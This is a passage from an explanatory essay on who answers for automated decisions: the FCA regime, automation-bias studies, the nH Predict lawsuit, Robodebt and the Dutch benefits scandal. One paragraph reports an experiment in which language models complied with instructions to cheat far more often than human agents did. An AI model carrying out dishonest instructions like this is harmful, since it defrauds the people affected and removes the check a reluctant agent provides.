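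In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported on AI in financial services. It found that the regime, which expects managers to show they understood and controlled the risks in their areas, clashes with AI models whose outputs nobody can explain. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee heard that some managers struggled to assess how opaque tools might harm consumers, and that fear of personal liability might be discouraging firms from adopting AI. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance it expects from managers.

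WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) explains that the FCA has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. Both regulators also told the committee that firms don't need a new senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mainly on the chief operations officer, who normally runs a firm's technology. But the chief risk officer oversees risk controls, and the manager in charge of loan applications is responsible for how the firm treats applicants. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that any of these people could escape responsibility by blaming the others.

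The problem of many hands can therefore recur among the owners themselves. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* describes firms in which one department is accountable for an AI system, another knows how it works and a third has access to its data. A manager might then own a lending tool without being able to see its results. The regime's map of responsibilities would show who owns what, but it wouldn't give her the data.

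### What counts as a reasonable step

When deciding whether a manager broke a conduct rule, the FCA looks for personal culpability, considering whether she acted deliberately and whether her conduct fell below a reasonable standard. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard applies this test to a hypothetical case. A manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, after advisers warn her that it may occasionally behave unexpectedly. She puts imperfect safeguards in place. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same outcome as before, but the other 5% suffer serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager isn't culpable but considers the question open under the current rules.

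The answer should depend heavily on the pilot. If the tool failed 5% of the time and the firm checked 100 typical cases, the chance of finding no failures would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about one in 170. So either the pilot revealed the failures and the manager accepted them, or nobody checked the outcomes properly, or the live customers differed from those in the pilot. The FCA could find out which of these happened from the firm's files and by questioning her. It could then ask whether she had a way of spotting the failures after launch and how soon she acted. None of this requires anyone to explain the model, so the clash the committee identified is narrower than it looks.

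A manager who approved a proprietary tool without being able to test it would be in a weak position. Addleshaw Goddard thinks detailed checks of such tools may be unrealistic, but if so, refusing to buy them might be a reasonable step.

HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry still find it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they don't fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to have some understanding of these systems. TheCityUK's submission, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, reports that some of the industry body's members wanted the FCA to provide worked examples for cases with complicated supply chains, while others wanted it to clarify the rules only where there was evidence of a problem.

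### Where the Mills Review expects the regime to strain

The FCA's board commissioned a wider review from Sheldon Mills, one of its own senior officials. Mills (2026) considered 140 written submissions for *The Mills Review*. The firms that responded wanted to know how to comply with the accountability model as they automated more of their work, and none wanted to change it.

Mills ranks uses of AI by how much the human still does, and judges how well the regime would cope with each.

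| Human's role | How the work is divided | How the regime copes, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | Works well |
| Collaborator | Human and AI work together | Works well |
| Consultant | AI recommends and the human decides | Works well, but the human may need to challenge the AI effectively |
| Approver | AI prepares actions and the human authorises them | Accountability stays clear, but oversight gets harder |
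| Observer | AI acts within limits and the human monitors | Accountability stays clear but is harder to exercise, and firms may struggle to show meaningful human control |

The last row describes an owner who is easy to identify but can't do much. Suppose an AI system changes 1,000 customers' credit limits an hour and gets 2% of them wrong. A manager who reads one report a day could find out about the problem after 480 wrong changes, even if her statement of responsibilities is clear. To exercise her responsibility, she would need an automatic alarm, a limit on how many changes the system can make before someone checks them, and a way to reverse the wrong ones.

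Mills warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible for what such systems do, and recommends that the FCA clarify what it expects of managers as the systems become more autonomous. But he also gives a reason to keep the regime. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business, but an individual manager would find it harder to think of a personal penalty that way.

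Most firms may not have reached the difficult stage yet. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a Bank of England and FCA survey, published in October 2026, in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that humans made and carried out. The survey describes only the firms that took part. The tenant's case would probably be classed as "consultant" because the caseworker made the decision, but it was closer to "approver" in practice because she had no reason of her own for refusing the claim.

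### What the regulator says good ownership looks like

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that there are 20 short case studies and stresses that they create no new requirements.

The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for the risks of an AI system from the design stage, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). They need to understand the technology well enough to challenge what others tell them, but they don't have to be experts in it. The compliance, risk and audit teams need the expertise to oversee AI and the authority to intervene. The FCA also suggests that firms negotiate a contractual right to advance notice of changes to a supplier's model.

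The examples of poor practice are more concrete. National Law Review reports that some firms deployed AI before deciding who was in charge of it, so staff who noticed a risk had no clear way to raise it. Gaps in accountability remained even after these firms added governance. Others accepted vendors' assurances without testing them, much as Abarca had. One firm had to redesign a product because the developer retired the model the product used.

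BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complained that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. The objection has some force, because a manager still can't look up how many test cases are enough or what error rate should make her stop using a system. But precise figures would be hard to set for a regime that covers everything from chatbots to mortgage lending. The meaning of "reasonable steps" will probably become clear only when the FCA brings a case about AI or publicly explains why it decided against one.

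Even so, the examples are useful for testing the owner-and-record rule, because the FCA expects far more than a name and a stored file.

### Accountable officials in Australia and Canada

Governments have copied the idea of a named owner for their own AI, usually with weaker consequences. Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government took effect in September 2024 and required each agency to designate an accountable official within 90 days. That official tells the central Digital Transformation Agency about new high-risk uses and answers for how the agency implements the policy, but not necessarily for any particular decision. A tenant who lost a benefit could therefore learn the official's name and still have nobody to ask about her claim. A revised policy from December 2025 came closer to the rule by also calling for an accountable owner for each significant use of AI and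 an internal register of those uses.

Canada makes the official in charge of a programme responsible for the automated systems it uses to make decisions. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, that official, an assistant deputy minister, must assess a system's likely impact before using it. The official must also test the system, monitor its results, tell people how to challenge a decision and give them a meaningful explanation of it. Systems with a greater impact need more senior approval, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest of the four impact levels.

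A forum can check the Canadian official's duties one by one, which makes it easier to tell when she has failed. But neither country lets an outside regulator approve these officials in advance or fine them personally, as the FCA and PRA can with bankers. Officials who neglect their duties mainly face ordinary civil service discipline, so much depends on whether their superiors want to find fault with a system they may have approved themselves.

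### How delegation changes the person who delegates

Distance from a decision can also change how people behave before anything has gone wrong. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, people saw the results of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it.

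The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. Some people wrote explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". Others chose example data to train the machine. A third group set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, and the machine's reports were based on that setting.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. This fell to roughly 75% among those who wrote explicit rules, and to between 12% and 16% among those who used the dial. People who chose example data were in between. Many participants seem to have been willing to benefit from a lie as long as they didn't have to state it explicitly.

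Other experiments gave written instructions to human and machine agents. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, human agents complied 42% of the time and language models 93%. In a task about reporting income for tax, the rates were 26% and 61%. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the specific task made the models comply less often, but usually didn't stop them entirely. These models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the general point that a person who delegates to a machine may lose the check that a reluctant employee provides.

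The head of the benefits office doesn't want to cheat anyone, but she might ask the vendor for a tool that "reduces overpayments", which is close to turning the dial towards profit. She would never tell a caseworker to refuse honest tenants who mention a sister, but a tool with that goal could lead to the same refusals without any such instruction.

The stakes in the experiments were small, and the label on the dial may have led some people to think that maximising profit was acceptable. Nobody asked the participants to justify their instructions afterwards, so the results don't show whether a named owner who expects questions would behave better. But they do suggest that she should have to state specific goals, such as a limit on the share of honest claims the tool may flag, and that the city should keep those instructions with the record.

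### What an owner needs

The head of the benefits office should at least be able to overturn the tenant's refusal without asking the vendor. She also needs a say before the city buys the tool, because an owner who inherits a signed contract may have no right to test the tool or be told about changes to the model. If only the city's chief executive can cancel the contract, he should be the named owner of the decision to keep it. The city could record this division of responsibility in a map like those British banks keep, but the tenant should need only one name, and that person should have the job of getting answers from the others.

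The owner shouldn't rely only on the vendor for information about test conditions, error rates and known failures, because the vendor has an interest in keeping the contract. She needs someone working for her who can rerun the tests and tell her when a reassuring figure doesn't mean much. The office should also routinely send her bad news, including successful appeals and complaints from caseworkers, so that she can't later avoid blame because the office kept her uninformed.

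All this takes money and time. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 278 claims, most of them honest. If rechecking each one properly takes half an hour, the office needs 139 hours, about four weeks of work for one caseworker. If the owner's budget assumes that the tool will replace that caseworker, she can't order the checks, even if her job description clearly says she is responsible. She also can't stop the tool unless she has enough staff to process claims without it.

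She must also face consequences for neglecting these duties and be protected from penalties for carrying them out. If the city judges her on how much the tool saves, suspending it will count against her. If the contract shields the vendor and the model company from every claim, she may be blamed for their failures, a risk that front-line staff face too.

Finally, the city has to plan for her departure. By the time the tribunal hears the appeal, the person who approved the tool may have another job. Her successor can explain what the office does now but may not know why the office accepted the error rate. The British regime expects large firms to take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information she needs, and regulators can still pursue the manager who left. The city could require a similar handover note, and every owner's contract could require her to answer the tribunal's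 questions after she leaves.

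## Can a human reviewer check a system they do not understand?

The head of the benefits office can't reread 10,000 claims herself, so she relies on caseworkers to catch the tool's mistakes before a refusal goes out. Lawmakers often rely on reviewers like them. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the United States, technology companies in six states have used AI since January 2026 to review requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, but licensed clinicians must make every decision not to pay. Even so, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the denial rates are inappropriately high and has sued for the records, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026).

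Lawmakers hope a person will notice the model's errors and consider circumstances the model doesn't account for. They also want someone who can answer for the result. A reviewer doesn't have to understand the model to do any of this. A caseworker who knows the benefit rules can read the tenant's file, find nothing wrong in it, and conclude that the score is mistaken.

To check a score, a reviewer needs evidence other than the score, the knowledge to interpret it and enough time to read it. She must also be free to overrule the score without damaging her career. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* warns that a reviewer can satisfy a legal requirement while lacking most of these. The tenant's caseworker found nothing in the file but still followed the score. Psychologists have studied this behaviour, called automation bias, since the 1990s.

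### Following a machine that is known to be fallible

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and an error of commission when they follow the machine's recommendation despite better evidence. The tenant's refusal was an error of commission.

The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both in a simulated flight task, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right.

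Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They did this even though they thought only about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. So convincing caseworkers that a tool makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it.

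The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. So a city could truthfully report that caseworkers make fewer mistakes with the tool, even if they rarely notice the tool's errors, which are the subject of the tenant's complaint.

Adding a second reviewer may not help. A later study from the same research group found that pairs of people were as likely as individuals to make both kinds of error.

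### Does being held accountable help?

The owner-and-record rule assumes that people take more care when they know they will be held accountable. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students in a simulated flight. Students made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Making students accountable for other things, such as response speed, did not bring the same improvement.

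This is encouraging for the rule, but much depends on what the city measures. Caseworkers have a reason to accept the score if the head of their office has to report how quickly it processes claims, but they have a reason to open the file if she has to report how many refusals turn out to be wrong.

Evidence from professionals is less favourable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that telling them they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may tend to feel accountable. Perhaps the researchers' instructions added little because pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes.

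A smaller experiment supports the first result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

Telling people that they are responsible for a decision seems less effective at getting them to check an AI system's advice than warning them that the system can make errors. In *Check the box!*, 93 people selected job applicants with help from an AI system. The researchers warned one group about possible errors, reminded another that they were responsible for the decision, and gave a control group neither message. In the first task, the warned group clicked on detailed information about 22 times on average, compared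 with 14.5 times in the responsibility group and 12.5 in the control group. Officially reminding caseworkers that "you remain responsible for every decision" may therefore achieve little unless someone checks their decisions and asks about them. Caseworkers would also benefit from seeing examples of the tool's mistakes.

### Following the advice one already agrees with

People defer to machines more in some cases than in others. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm's prediction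 than the expert's.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it occurred about equally whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the pattern. They suspect that officials had become more alert after a national scandal exposed discrimination in how the Dutch authorities used an algorithm. If so, the effect can be reduced, though it might return once people forget the scandal.

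In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a mock system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers showed a related tendency to trust and follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. This tendency helps when it leads an experienced officer to resist bad advice. But a caseworker who already suspects people whose relatives have just moved out is unlikely to question a tool that flags them. The city would then treat the agreement as confirmation, although the caseworker and the tool may share the same bias.

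### Reviewing advice from current AI

Language models make the reviewer's task harder because they give fluent reasons along with their answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice, even though they were free to disregard the advice and had enough medical knowledge to do so.

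In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) found something similar among 1,372 people solving reasoning puzzles. In their first experiment, access to an AI assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 points when the assistant was wrong. In a later experiment, they paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Performance improved, but wrong advice still lowered it. Money and feedback both give people a reason to check, though neither is the same as having to justify a decision.

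Explaining each output to reviewers doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with help from a language model. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation therefore helps most when the reviewer can compare it with something. A caseworker could check in a minute whether "the claimant's sister still appears on the council-tax register", but she would have no record to check if the explanation were "the household pattern is atypical".

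*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 experiment, also found no clear benefit from transparency. An automated aid recommended one of two manoeuvres and was sometimes wrong. People with a transparent version followed its wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people without the added information. With only 56 participants, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that transparency made people more likely to follow wrong advice. Participants followed wrong advice less often than correct advice, so they must have noticed some errors.

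In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Spatola (2026) discusses when explanations help. Checking the explanation must be easier than doing the task unaided, and the reviewer must have a reason to make the effort. In his own research, people who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more over time than people whose system supported their own thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, the people given direct answers were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

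Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge cases themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain some of the drop. If caseworkers lose skill in the same way, the city's safeguard would weaken over the years even if the tool and the rules stayed the same.

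The order of work also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty while receiving wrong advice from a supposed AI system. They were more accurate when they made their own judgement before seeing the advice. The benefits office could easily do the same by hiding the score until the caseworker has recorded a provisional decision. It could then also see from the record how often the score changed her mind.

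### When review makes the results worse

A reviewer who notices some errors can still do more harm than good. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a model decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. Reviewers check all of them and correct 60 of the errors. They also wrongly overturn 98 of the 9,800 sound decisions, which is only 1%. The number of errors rises:

200 − 60 + 98 = 238

If the city counted only the corrections, it would report that human review had saved 60 people from a mistake. To see the harm, it would also have to check a sample of the decisions that reviewers changed.

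More generally, let e be the share of cases that the model gets wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of sound decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

In the example, e is 2% and f is 1%, so reviewers would have to catch 49% of the errors to break even, but they caught only 30%. As a model improves, e gets smaller and reviewers have to be more accurate to break even.

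The result is very different if reviewers see only cases where the model is often wrong. In the earlier example, the tenant's city flagged 278 claims, 198 honest and 80 false. Reviewers with the same abilities would clear about 59 of the honest claims and let through about one false claim. This is a good reason for the city to concentrate its caseworkers on flagged claims instead of having them glance at every claim.

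Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. A wrongly refused tenant may lose her home, while a wrongly approved claim costs the city money it may be able to recover. If the reviewers' 60 corrections had all prevented wrongful refusals and their 98 mistakes had all been overpayments, the city might reasonably prefer 238 errors to 200.

Experiments suggest that the problem is common. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat people alone where people outperformed the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. However, most participants in such experiments are not professional reviewers, and a real caseworker can phone the tenant and get information the tool doesn't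 have.

### Does human review make bad tools acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do what these policies expect.

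His larger worry is that such policies can help bring faulty tools into use and let others shift the blame for mistakes onto the human reviewer. A council might reject a tool that wrongly flags hundreds of honest tenants if the tool refused benefits by itself. If the vendor adds that "a caseworker makes the final decision", the same tool looks acceptable, even though nobody has tested whether caseworkers catch its mistakes. When a refusal later turns out to be wrong, the city and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

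Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the proposal. He does not propose simply removing the human reviewer.

Supporters of human review can reply that many of the failures come from poor working conditions. Caseworkers who see the score first, have two minutes per claim and never learn which refusals were wrong will probably do badly. The experiments suggest that reviewers do better when they are held accountable for accuracy, see examples of the tool's errors and make a first judgement without the score. Spatola recommends testing whether reviewers can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users,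 since misunderstanding what a system can do is a significant cause of harm.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Green would accept oversight that an agency had shown to work. The city could test its caseworkers with old claims whose correct outcome it knows. It might add 50 honest claims wrongly rated "suspect" to the training queue, along with some false claims that the tool had correctly flagged. If caseworkers cleared only 15 of the 50 honest claims, the head of the office would know not to present their review as a safeguard. The city could run this test without understanding the model, but it would have to be willing to abandon or redesign the process if caseworkers failed.

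### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on the nearest person, who had little control over it. Elish compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

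One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room made it seem closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Investigators and the press put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on misleading information.

Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft and did not recover. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had left them with little practice in this kind of flying. Elish complains that public accounts tend to focus on the last human action and overlook how designers and managers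 set up the conditions for it, though she doesn't claim that operators are always innocent.

The tenant's caseworker is in a similar position. Her name is on the refusal, but the vendor designed the rating and a team leader chose the threshold. Naming the head of the office as owner would move some of the blame to someone with more control, unless the city appointed an owner who also couldn't change anything.

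Studies of blame give some support to Elish's argument. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and an automated car shared control. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both did, they blamed the human more.

The prospect of blame can also affect how reviewers treat good advice. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) presented mock jurors with a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with about 73% when an AI system had detected the bleed and 50% when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to agree with the AI even when she has doubts, because jurors are less likely to side against her if the AI made the same mistake.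 The caseworker has the same incentive if the city investigates only the false claims she approved against the tool's advice. To balance it, the city would also have to investigate the honest claims she refused on that advice.

### The nH Predict litigation

The nH Predict lawsuit, filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, depends on whether UnitedHealth's human reviewers made their own decisions. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Hospitals often discharge members of these plans to a skilled nursing facility, where the insurer pays only while they need daily skilled care.

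According to the complaint, as summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients to estimate how long the patient should stay and when they should leave. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The complaint alleges that the insurer declared him safe to go home two and a half weeks after his doctor ordered physical therapy, although a therapist's notes described paralysed and weak muscles. He appealed and lost, then stayed in the facility, at a cost of about $150,000, until he died a year later.

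UnitedHealth Group disputes this account of how the tool was used. The company says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, and about 122 physicians called medical directors. A coordinator may approve care but not deny it. If she can't determine that the care is necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides.

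If this description is accurate, UnitedHealth had the kind of human review that lawmakers ask for. The plaintiffs allege in their complaint that the review did not work that way in practice, because the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the tool's predictions, even when a patient needed more care. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* notes that the news site STAT had also reported, in the same week, that managers pressed staff to use the technology to cut costs. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected.

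For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to averages and not to each patient, it would have given staff a strong reason to agree with the estimate. A coordinator who can't deny care might still influence the outcome by declining to approve another week and referring the case to the medical director. The director would then review a case that someone under pressure had selected and described. The plaintiffs have to prove, among other things, that this happened.

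The most quoted allegation, that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, rests on weak evidence. The plaintiffs derive it from the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. We can infer very little from this about the other 99,800 denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If so few patients appeal, the company also can't use the small number of reversals as evidence that its reviewers catch most mistakes.

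In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed and did not require the patients to exhaust Medicare's appeals process first (DLA Piper, 2025). UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their claims, so the central question is whether the company kept that promise.

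The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and records of how its internal AI Review Board supervised the tool. The company must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The magistrate judge noted a Senate staff report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a link, but other policy changes could also have contributed.

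She did not order the company to produce the tool's source code, rules or data, because she was not persuaded that these were relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs can instead test whether physicians really decided by examining how often physicians departed from the projected date and what happened to staff who did. The company's account becomes more credible if medical directors regularly approved stays well beyond the projection, and the plaintiffs' account becomes more credible if payment nearly always stopped on the projected day.

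UnitedHealth later asked to add another defence, based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over rates filed with a regulator. The magistrate judge allowed this on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected members. It had also made no finding on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage, a question the March order expressly left for later.

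## Would an owner and a record have prevented the known failures?

The nH Predict case may take years to resolve, but courts and inquiries have examined several older failures of automated decision-making in detail. Four of them are good tests of the owner-and-record rule: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud, and the British Post Office's prosecutions of people who ran its branches.

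People could have understood how the decisions in all these cases were made, but accountability still failed. Robodebt relied on simple division, MiDAS applied fixed rules, and the Post Office's Horizon system was ordinary accounting software with bugs. Only the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from data, and it used the model just to select claims for staff to check. A rule that would not have helped in these cases is unlikely to do better with a language model, whose mistakes are harder to recognise.

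### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. From 2015, the scheme later known as Robodebt estimated fortnightly income by income averaging, which spread a year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government then expected people in her position to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

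According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. That is about A$2,000 each, but some lost far more. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 the welfare agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne.

Several people were in charge of the Robodebt scheme. Scott Morrison started it as minister for social services, his department was responsible for benefits law, and the Department of Human Services ran it. The government also had plenty of records. In 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2018, an outside law firm reached much the same view, and the department left the firm's advice in draft. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, obtained over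 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

The victims had no forum that could quickly stop the scheme. In 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to benefit decisions, began ruling that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The government did not contest these rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were published, and kept sending debt notices to everyone else. The tenant's city could similarly pay her after she won her appeal and keep using the tool on other claimants. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) listed the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the information commissioner's office and the lawyers involved among the checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme.

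The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was invalid. A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

Consequences for individuals came later and were milder. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the civil service code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, partly because it could not impose sanctions, according to Curtis in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. It later reversed that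 decision and reported in March 2026.

NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials from the social services department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, and blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that he had received misleading advice. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said that this cleared him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he had misled Cabinet. The Royal Commission and the NACC had examined much of the same evidence but disagreed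 about Morrison, the most senior person involved.

The NACC did not have enough admissible evidence to refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Criminal courts cannot use key admissions made during the NACC's investigation. So getting a full account from someone can make it harder to punish them.

Australia already had officials in charge and a detailed record, so requiring both would probably not have prevented the failure. The most damaging gap was that the tribunal could reject the method in one case without stopping the government from using it in the next.

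### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. For years it demanded the entire benefit back if a parent could not account for part of the costs. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and a mother could not prove she had paid €500 of her €2,000 share. She would have to repay the full €10,000. Officials often attributed such debts to intent or gross negligence, which ruled out an affordable payment plan. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

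From 2013 the authority used a learning model to choose claims for checking by hand. Staff could see that the model had rated a claim high risk, but not why. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the national data protection authority later found discriminatory. Of the software in these four cases, this model most resembles the tenant's scoring tool. But it did not create the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which officials fully understood. They also applied that rule to families selected by other means, such as the customers of a childminding agency they suspected of fraud.

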